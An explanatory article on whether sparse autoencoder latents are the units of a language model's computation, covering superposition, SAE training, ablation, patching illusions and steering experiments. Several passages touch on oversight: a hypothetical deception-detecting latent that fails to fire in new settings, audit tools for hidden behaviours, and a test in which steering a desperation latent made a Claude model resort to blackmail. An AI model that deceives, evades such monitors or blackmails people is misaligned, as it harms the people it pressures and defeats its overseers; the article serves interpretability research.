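# Whether sparse autoencoder latents are the units of a language model's computation

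## What sparse autoencoder latents are and why their status is disputed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called latents, and many can be given plain labels, such as "Arabic script" or "mathematical prose". The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the steps the network carries out internally. Some researchers think latents are the variables the model computes with. Others think they only sort the model's internal states into recognisable groups, and that the model computes in some other way.

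### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. At first it encodes only the token itself. Each layer then adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The stream after any layer is therefore the sum of the initial encoding and everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). After the last layer, the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token. The activations of any of these parts are the values it takes on a given input.

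The neurons are in the MLP, which multiplies its input by a matrix to get one number per neuron, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. This function is classically ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A second matrix converts the result into the update for the residual stream. Neurons look like natural parts to study because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such parts, since no operation there treats one coordinate axis differently from the others.

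In practice, neurons proved hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. An observer who knows only that it is active learns little about what the model has recognised.

### Superposition

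The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature here is a property or variable that the model itself represents or uses, such as "this text is in French".

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how three features can fit into two dimensions. The features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the network stores the vector (2, 0). The dot products of that vector with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference from the overlap between directions. A ReLU sets them to zero, which recovers the original feature strengths of 2, 0 and 0.

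The scheme fails when features are active at the same time. If the second feature is also active, with strength 1, the stored vector becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the second feature wrongly appears inactive. If all three are equally active, the vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is active. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs. Two independent features that each occur on 1% of tokens occur together on only 0.01% of them.

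Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features on perpendicular directions, which do not overlap, also produce polysemantic neurons if those directions are at 45° to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

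### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition does hold, the neurons are the wrong axes and the task is to find the feature directions. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, with one number per latent:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

Its decoder rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of z is that latent's activation strength. Training minimises

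loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second charges for every unit of latent activation. The constant λ sets the price of activity. Training usually fixes the columns of D at length one. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the charge by making z tiny and the columns long.

The three directions above can serve as a toy dictionary, with offsets of zero and λ = 0.1. For the activation (2, 0.2), the encoder computes 2, −0.83 and −1.17, and the ReLU leaves z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), so one active latent has replaced two numbers, leaving a remainder of (0, 0.2). The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.24. Lowering the latent's activation to 1.95 would reduce the loss slightly, to 0.2375. Barez and colleagues describe this effect as shrinkage, in which the penalty pushes latent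 activations below their proper values. Newer designs avoid it, for instance by keeping only the k largest entries of z (Top-k) or by learning a threshold for each latent (JumpReLU).

Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at once. Remainders also matter more at scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

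The loss does not depend on what the model does next with the activation. If the next layer in the toy case uses only the second coordinate, the reconstruction (2, 0) loses everything that layer needs. The loss is 0.24, the same as it would be if the layer ignored the second coordinate and nothing important were lost. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that, because training does not use a latent's downstream effects, those effects can later serve as an independent check.

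### Ablation, patching and circuits

Checks of that kind rely on interventions such as ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Researchers then measure how the output changes. If ablating an "Arabic script" latent on an Arabic text makes Arabic tokens less probable, some later step depended on that latent. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the latent, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its removal.

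Patching replaces a unit's activation with the value that the same unit takes on another input. For example, a researcher can record a unit's activation on the prompt "The capital of Italy is" and insert it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the unit carries information about which country is at issue. Because the prompts share their grammar and topic, the result isolates the country in a way that ablation cannot. To patch or ablate a latent, researchers splice the SAE into the model and add the reconstruction error back in. With that error held fixed, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the spliced model gives the same outputs as the original until someone changes a latent.

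A circuit is a small set of units and the connections among them that accounts for a behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) continue a repeated phrase. The first marks each token with the token that came before it. The second uses those marks to find where the current token occurred earlier, and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. The units can also be sparse autoencoder latents, or the latents of transcoders, which are sparse networks that replace whole MLP layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* considers 425,984 candidate latents for a 26-layer model. Circuits made of latents are usually called "feature circuits" because, as the same paper explains, researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses, though this interpretation is disputed.

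### "True features" or groups of activations

The hopeful reading began when Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary and saw latents split. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did, and one of these preferred base64 strings that encode ordinary text. To explain this, they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a smaller one merges neighbouring features into coarser latents. They left open whether models actually consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

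Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical case for the conjecture in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They start from the finding that an image network's response to a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its responses to each alone. They argue that, under certain conditions, a network trained to classify will encode the variables behind its data as such sums, and that sparse coding can then recover the variables individually. One condition is that every variable matters to the task. The argument therefore assumes part of what is disputed for language models, that the variables behind the data are also the ones the network uses. On the practical side, Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to stronger methods of dictionary learning because a stronger method might extract features the model cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful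 as an MLP layer.

However, making dictionaries larger is not enough to support the conjecture. Sharkey and colleagues observe that if dictionaries keep getting larger and sparser, they end up with one latent per data point. Such a dictionary would reconstruct its training data perfectly, using a single active latent each time, but would explain nothing.

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue for the rival view in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of a layer's states, from features of the model, which are the units its computation uses. For example, a model might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, with later layers that use colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents could learn either blue, red, square and circle, or the four combinations. Both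 dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the first needs two active latents per object and the second only one. The sparsity penalty depends on total activation, which is 2 for the first dictionary and about 1.41 for the second if the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of length one. The SAE will therefore learn combinations such as "blue square", which no later layer uses as a unit.

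Their other examples do not depend on the objection about sparsity. Ten neurons may jointly compute x² while the next step uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space. The other directions also vary with x, so the activations alone do not show which one the next step uses. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together.

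*SplInterp* (2025) shows that SAEs generalise k-means clustering, which divides data into k groups and represents every point by the centre of its group. An SAE also divides activations into groups, one for each set of latents that can be active together, but its output can vary with the input within a group. A model might compute with exactly these groups, so the result doesn't rule out that latents are the units of its computation. But it does mean that a good reconstruction is no evidence that they are.

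Good labels don't settle the dispute either. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, 46% of latents received a concept name that passed a standard test, compared with 25% of neurons and 20% of random directions. On a harder test, the shares were 25%, 7% and 4%. Latents were clearly easier to name, but a "blue square" latent would also pass a naming test, because it fires on blue squares and nothing else. Separate tests are needed for the stronger claim in dispute, that latents are units of computation, meaning parts that can be used to describe the model's own steps correctly, including what would happen if someone changed a part.

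### Why the answer matters

Developers and auditors already use latents to look for behaviour that may not be visible in a model's outputs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE features among the practical tools used in its alignment assessment. *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates techniques for uncovering hidden behaviours, gives an AI investigator the most active latents of a 70-billion-parameter model on 50 prompts, with their labels. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses sparse features as audit variables across a panel of models.

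Latents that merely correlate with a behaviour can help an audit, as long as auditors treat them as leads to follow up, but correlation is not enough for a monitor that must work in new situations. Heimersheim (2024), in *Are the features learned by the model the same...*, imagines an SAE trained on a model's activations while it plays Civilization and Risk. One latent fires on strategic deception, and a developer uses it as an alarm. But the model has no feature for strategic deception. Its deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics, and the activations for deceptive moves in those two games happened to cluster in one direction. When the power-dynamics feature leads to deception in another setting, the activations may fall outside that cluster, and the latent would then fail to fire.

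## What would show that a latent is a unit of computation

Someone who calls a latent a feature of the model may mean any of four things. The first is that the latent is interpretable, so a person can briefly describe when it fires. The second is that it carries information, so an observer can infer some property of the input from its activation. The third is that it has causal effects, so changing it changes the output. The fourth, which is the one in dispute, is that it is a unit of computation, so the model's own steps can be correctly described in terms of it.

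Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Chughtai and Bushnaq's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a model that takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent. In the data, every pair happens to lie on one complicated curve, so the curve shows up in the model's activations, and an SAE could assign latents to segments of it. Those latents would carry true information about the data, but no step in the model uses the curve.

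Causal effects can also be misleading, because an intervention on a latent can have the expected effect even when the latent is only close to the right unit. If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with a direction the model uses, pushing the activations one unit along the latent moves the real variable by 0.8, so the output changes much as expected. A reader suggested that such interventions were more or less sufficient, and the reply on the same page was that they give some signal but are "not ambitious enough" as a standard.

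A unit of computation doesn't have to be interpretable. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of a counter in a program's loop, which has a simple and definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate the counter would struggle to label it.

### Modelling a representation and modelling a computation

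Olah (2025), in the informal and explicitly preliminary note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains why the fourth claim needs its own evidence. An ordinary SAE describes what a layer represents, and for that purpose, Olah writes, "much can be forgiven". Its latents may be awkward for explaining what the model does next, but they don't misrepresent the activations.

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it amounts to a proposal about how the layer computes that output. It can have readable latents and a low error on its training data and still work differently from the layer. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by quite different steps.

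An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it matches the model's intermediate steps as well as its output. This matters because two mechanisms that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Olah points out that a transcoder has limited room to use a different mechanism, since it has to match the model's true internal state after every layer it replaces. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every operation would probably have to use the same algorithm. A transcoder can still learn the wrong mechanism, however, and Olah's note includes a small network on which one does.

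Olah treats simplicity as separate from correctness. An explanation may be correct but longer than necessary, for example because it uses many latents to approximate one continuous quantity. The extra length makes the model harder to understand.

Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that standard transcoders have problems similar to those they describe for SAEs. A reader gave them the example of a layer that only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve. A transcoder could learn one latent for each segment of the curve and predict where that segment ends up. It would be accurate on the data, but the layer applies the same rotation everywhere, including at points off the curve where the transcoder has no suitable latent.

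### A model that draws animals

A thought experiment from an online debate among interpretability researchers illustrates the difference between having causal effects and being a unit of computation. In it, a model draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into continuous variables, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw the picture from those variables alone. The later layers have no separate variable for "giraffe", but an SAE trained on them may well find a giraffe latent.

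Sparsity can favour latents for individual examples over latents for the variables that describe them. Suppose the variables are height and ear size relative to the head, and the training data contain only a giraffe at (5, 1), an elephant at (4, 6) and a mouse at (1, 2). A dictionary with one latent for each animal reconstructs the data perfectly with one active latent per animal, while a dictionary with one latent for each variable needs two to do the same. The usual sparsity penalty also favours the dictionary of animals. If all directions have length one, switching to it from the dictionary of variables reduces total activation from 6 to 5.1 for the giraffe, from 10 to 7.2 for the elephant and from 3 to 2.2 for the mouse.

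The giraffe latent would pass most ordinary tests. It fires only on giraffes, so it is easy to label. Ablating it changes the activations from (5, 1) to (0, 0), which ruins the drawing. Replacing it with the elephant latent at its usual strength changes the activations to (4, 6), and the model draws an elephant.

Problems arise when the latent is used to explain the next step. Suppose a later layer draws a long neck whenever height is above 4.5. Only the giraffe is that tall, so the rule "draw a long neck if the giraffe latent is active" is right for every animal in the training data. But the rule can fail on unseen animals. If each latent's activation is measured relative to its activation on its own animal, an unseen animal at (5, 6) is about 0.23 giraffe plus 0.96 elephant, and the model gives it a long neck because its height is 5. Another at (4.4, 5) is about 0.25 giraffe plus 0.79 elephant,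 and the model gives it no long neck. The giraffe latent is more active on the second animal than on the first, so no activation threshold gives the right answer for both.

A correct rule does exist in terms of the animal latents:

5 × giraffe + 4 × elephant + 1 × mouse > 4.5

But the left-hand side is just height, calculated from the animals. In Olah's terms, the giraffe rule is mechanistically unfaithful, while the longer rule is faithful but not simple, because with a thousand animals it would need a thousand terms. Some states also cannot be represented. An animal at (6, 1), slightly taller than the giraffe and with the same ears, would need 1.23 giraffe minus 0.04 elephant, but SAE activations cannot be negative.

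The example shows that a mismatch is possible, but it may be less likely in real language models. One reply in the original debate was that a language model handles a huge number of tasks but performs few of them at once, so even the variables within a task are rarely active. An SAE also has a limited number of latents, so it may do better to use fifty for the attributes of animals than a thousand for the animals themselves.

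Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that SAEs do not always find combinations. If a layer represents three colours and three shapes at once, a dictionary of colour-shape pairs needs nine active latents, while a dictionary of separate colours and shapes needs six, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate ones. The model might still be using the pairs, because the sparsest description of a layer need not be the one that later layers use.

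### Tests that could tell the two views apart

The animal example suggests ways to test whether latents are units of computation or only groupings of activations. The table lists what each view predicts.

| Test | If latents are units | If latents are groupings |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiency:** keep a few latents and ablate the rest | The behaviour survives, including on new inputs | The behaviour may survive on familiar inputs, but often needs many latents |
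| **Necessity:** ablate only those few latents | The behaviour disappears and little else changes | The behaviour may disappear, but so do others that share its variables |
| **Intermediate steps:** change a latent and measure what happens next | Later steps change as the explanation predicts | The output may match while the steps in between do not |
| **New situations:** predict behaviour outside the training distribution | Predictions hold | Predictions fail where familiar combinations break up |
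| **Remainder:** examine what the dictionary fails to reconstruct | It is small and the model makes little use of it | It has structure that the model uses |
| **Retraining:** train new dictionaries on the same model | The same latents return | Latents change with the dictionary's size and training data |
| **Comparison:** run the same tests on random dictionaries and rival units | Latents do clearly better on causal tests | Latents are easier to label but have little causal advantage |

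Both sufficiency and necessity need to be tested. If two latents can each produce a behaviour alone, ablating either one has no effect, even though the model uses both. A sufficiency test can also miss a latent's role, because keeping only that latent will not produce a behaviour that needs another one too. Studies of circuits therefore usually report how much of a behaviour the circuit preserves on its own and how much remains when the circuit is removed. On familiar inputs, neither score can settle whether a latent is a unit of computation, because the giraffe latent would do well on both.

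The most direct tests check whether an explanation in terms of latents predicts the model's intermediate steps and its behaviour in new situations. In the drawing model, a researcher could raise height while holding ear size fixed and see whether the neck changes as predicted. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The researcher has to make the prediction before seeing the result, because afterwards they can always find some weighted mixture of latents that fits. The test also has to use states that the model can handle, since even a correct explanation would fail if the intervention broke the model.

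The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct matters because an explanation in terms of latents leaves it out. Circuit studies often keep this part as an "error node". Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the error's size and direction, so the error is not just noise. They also cite a study in which replacing GPT-2 small's activations with SAE reconstructions cut its performance by 10% when the SAEs were trained on task-specific data, and by 40% when they were trained on the full distribution.

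The usual score for this test, "loss recovered", can make an SAE look better than it is. It compares the increase in prediction loss from inserting the SAE with the increase from setting a whole layer to zero. In an example from a reply to Bushnaq in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a model's loss rises from 2 to 3 with the SAE and from 2 to 13 with the layer zeroed. The SAE has then recovered 10 of the 11 points, or about 91%, but a model with a loss of 3 is much weaker than one with a loss of 2. Bushnaq prefers the measure from the GPT-4 test described earlier, which is the computing power needed to train an equally weak model.

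Retraining an SAE is better for showing that its latents are not units of computation than for showing that they are. An SAE retrained on the same data might find the same latents every time, even if the model does not compute with them. Changing the SAE's training data is more informative, because the language model stays the same. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. This dependence on training data counts against the claim that SAEs find the model's fundamental units, but it is not decisive, because the SAEs trained on pretraining text may have seen too few refusals.

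Almost any large change to a layer will affect the output, so a latent's causal effect is weak evidence unless it is compared with the effects of random directions of the same size. Latents could beat random directions and still be worse units than neurons or weight components, so those need the same test.

### Where researchers disagree

The most ambitious position is that a model has one true set of features and that a good enough SAE would find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define such a set more precisely as canonical units, which are unique, complete and atomic. This means that there is only one such set, that it leaves nothing out and that its members do not break down into smaller ones. They doubt that SAEs find such a set. If one existed and people could understand every member, auditors could in principle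 check each feature for danger.

Smith argues that this assumption was widespread in the field, though few people stated it, and that it is probably false. A chess program may follow the rule for moving a knight because many small circuits together produce legal moves, even though no variable represents the rule. A latent for Arabic is also only a partial explanation, because the model could be recognising the alphabet or something about the grammar.

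In Smith's own work on small Pythia models, a family of open language models, some latents appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural in a circuit for relative clauses. But the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. Smith concludes that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may differ from one circuit to another. Smith later wrote in a review of the essay that its title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong". Smith considers a weaker version more defensible, in which models compute with individual directions but people may not be able to interpret them all.

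Others think that several descriptions can be valid at different levels of detail. A reader of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argued that analysing a computation at more than one level is useful, and that later computation may show how the model combines the pieces. The reply was that the same defence would work for neurons, which describe a layer with no reconstruction error. If a researcher has to study later computation to work out how the pieces combine, the dictionary leaves the main part of the computation unexplained. The reader answered that neurons make it much harder to see which concepts a model represents, and that once researchers know the concepts, it hardly matters whether the model uses "red" and "square" or "red square". Adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" should give the same answer as measuring the effect of "red", if those are the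 only red things.

Bushnaq gives a stronger reason to doubt that one dictionary is enough. The model itself may use more than one description. For example, a thousand animal features might all lie in a space of fifty attributes. Circuits that look up facts about elephants would read the elephant direction, while others would read "furry" to predict trouble for people with allergies, or "size", which also applies to houses and economies. A dictionary of animals would give the circuit that reads "size" a thousand small connections, and a dictionary of attributes would give the circuit for elephant facts fifty. Including both dictionaries at full strength would count every activation twice. Halving their strength would fix the reconstruction but make every circuit messy.

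One commenter objected that the attributes are the real base units, since an elephant is only a bundle of them. Bushnaq replied that the elephant direction overlaps only slightly with any single attribute (roughly 1/√50, or 0.14), so circuits can read it separately. Calling the attributes basic would not make those circuits easier to find. If this is how language models work, some latents could be units for some circuits and poor descriptions of others, and no single dictionary would pass every test.

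On one view, latents are useful for discovery even if they are not units of computation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs have done badly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control, and well when the task was to find an unknown one. They describe a study that looked for concepts that predict how much engagement a news headline gets. Researchers used an SAE to find candidate concepts, and could then label the headlines for each concept directly and check whether it predicted engagement. They no longer needed the SAE for that check, so an unreliable latent could waste their time but not corrupt the result. Leask and colleagues also think SAEs may remain useful, and suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

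The last position is that researchers should look for the units in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it transforms activations. Sharkey and colleagues observe that SAEs break down a mechanism's inputs and outputs, but not the mechanism itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the learned structure of the parameters. Bushnaq suggests first splitting the weights into simple circuits, then inferring the features from the directions those circuits read and write. In the animal example, that should reveal both the elephant direction and the size direction.

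One reader told Chughtai and Bushnaq that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. A full explanation would therefore need to connect the weights to the activations that real inputs produce.

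## Interventions on single latents

The simplest causal test changes one latent and leaves the others alone. Researchers can ablate the latent or steer with it, which means adding its direction to the activations or holding its activation at a chosen value ("clamping" it) while the model generates text. Steering produced the best-known evidence that latents do more than sort activations into groups.

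### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, one of which fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped this latent to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*.

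Two other latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity* are more informative, because steering with them changed more than the topic. One fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Clamping it to three times its maximum activation made Claude invent an error message for correct code. When the code did have a bug, clamping the latent to a large negative value made Claude print the result the code would have given without it. The other latent fires on functions that add numbers. Clamping it while Claude evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 changed the answer from 2 to 3, and Claude explained that the function returned a sum.

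The researchers had labelled these latents from texts where they were active, then steered the model with them in texts where they were inactive. The steering therefore tested predictions based on the labels, and Templeton and colleagues took its success as compelling evidence that the labels match how the model uses the latents. The results show that later layers respond to these directions in specific ways, but not that the model uses each direction as a separate part of its computation.

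A strong intervention can steer well even with a badly aligned latent. Setting a latent to ten times its maximum moves the activations by twice that maximum along the direction the model really uses, even if the cosine between the two directions is only 0.2. The latent's label may also fit only the top of its range. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own relevance scores, the median text that activates the bridge latent is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues answer that the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour, and that very weak ones may mean little.

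Other directions might also have worked. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering directions for five traits in two models and found that many geometrically different directions changed behaviour in the same way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared the direction for a target task with other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the target direction had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target direction scored 0.544, which would also have looked like a success without the comparisons, but three of the comparison directions scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665.

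### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can give the right answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen even though the new value comes from a real input, which makes patching look safer than steering.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units, with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

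0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives the hidden state (5, 0, 5). Patching the first unit's value of 5 into the first hidden state gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Patching the second unit replaces 0 with 0, so the output doesn't change either.

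The direction halfway between those two units is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two hidden states have components of 1/√2 and 5/√2 along it. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0), so the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, although this direction doesn't involve the third unit. The size of the patch came from the difference in the first unit, but the patch changed the output through the second.

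Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to a person the model has to name. The correct answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads signal which name to ignore, that later heads use that signal, and that the MLP in layer 8, which lies between them, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used optimisation to find a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the signal.

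| What they patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% (the preference grew) |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that has no effect of its own destroyed most of the result, though it should have made no difference. The paper also found a working direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the removal test, and the paper recommends searching for directions in the residual stream.

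Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as an ordinary feature of distributed representations. They note that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. They also apply the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal. Removing the part that cannot affect the output lowers the patch's result from 5 to 1.8, so the correct unit fails the test.

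That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If the direction is scaled back to length one, the patch gives 5 again, but the same test on the misleading direction also gives 5. The removal test can't be used to distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues concede that the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal if the hidden units are redefined by a rotation. Calling that direction an illusion assumes that the network should be divided into its own components, but the dispute over latents is about the right way to divide a model.

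SAE latents should be less exposed to this problem than directions found by searching for an effect. SAE training ignores effects on the output, so it does not reward including a direction along which activations never vary. However, strong steering can push a model into states that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how such states can activate "hidden pathways", computations that never occur on natural inputs.

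To measure how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models and made sure they were silent on every test prompt. They then used an optimisation method to search for directions that changed the model's choice of pronoun. When the planted pathways drove neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of the successful directions relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one grammar task when the search had to avoid the genuine direction. These checks can miss pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range, so the low figures do not prove that the problem is rare.

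### Two latents for "green"

Even a reliable intervention may have an effect that the latent's label does not predict. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active latents, A and B, that both looked like "green". The latents came from a transcoder, not an SAE. Both fired on similar texts about green and directly promoted green-related tokens. Inhibiting latent B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting latent A had no effect.

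Latents A and B differed in what they connected to. Goel and colleagues ranked each latent's connections to later latents by their weight, adjusted for how often the two latents are active together. Without that adjustment, a strong connection between latents that never fire on the same text would rank highly. Latent B connected to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while latent A connected to latents for hexadecimal colour codes. This suggested a new test, in which the model had to give the hexadecimal value of green. Inhibiting latent A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The model therefore used latent A for at least this task, despite the earlier null result.

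Goel and colleagues then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
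| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual basis for a label was hardly better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but in a group of four, a score of 0.355 still means the right latent ranked second on average. The sample is small, the groups were chosen to be confusing, and the team describes its results as preliminary. The results still matter to auditors, because only one of several latents related to desperation made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers steered with it. That latent's connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it, as the others were.

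A larger study, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), suggests that a latent's label often does not match its effect on the model's output. The study sampled 6,800 latents from two Gemma 2 models and gave each two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens a latent fires on match the tokens its direction promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Few latents scored high on both. One that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". Latents in early layers tended to have high input scores, and those in late layers high output scores. Many in the middle layers scored high on neither, so this kind of test is least informative about latents that may serve as intermediate steps.

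A latent can also fire less consistently than its label suggests. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activated each latent. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, only 82 fired on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. A list of top examples would not reveal which latents these were.

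### Latents that are active on many tokens

SAE training favours latents that are rarely active, yet some "dense" latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these latents are accidents of training, as researchers had suspected. They removed the dense latents' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so dense latents reflect something in the activations.

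Sun and colleagues identified six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents track or do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation |
| Context-binding | The idea currently under discussion | Steering |
| Nullspace | How uncertain the model's next-token prediction is | Ablation |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Tokens the latent directly promotes |
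| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Correlation |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Geometry |

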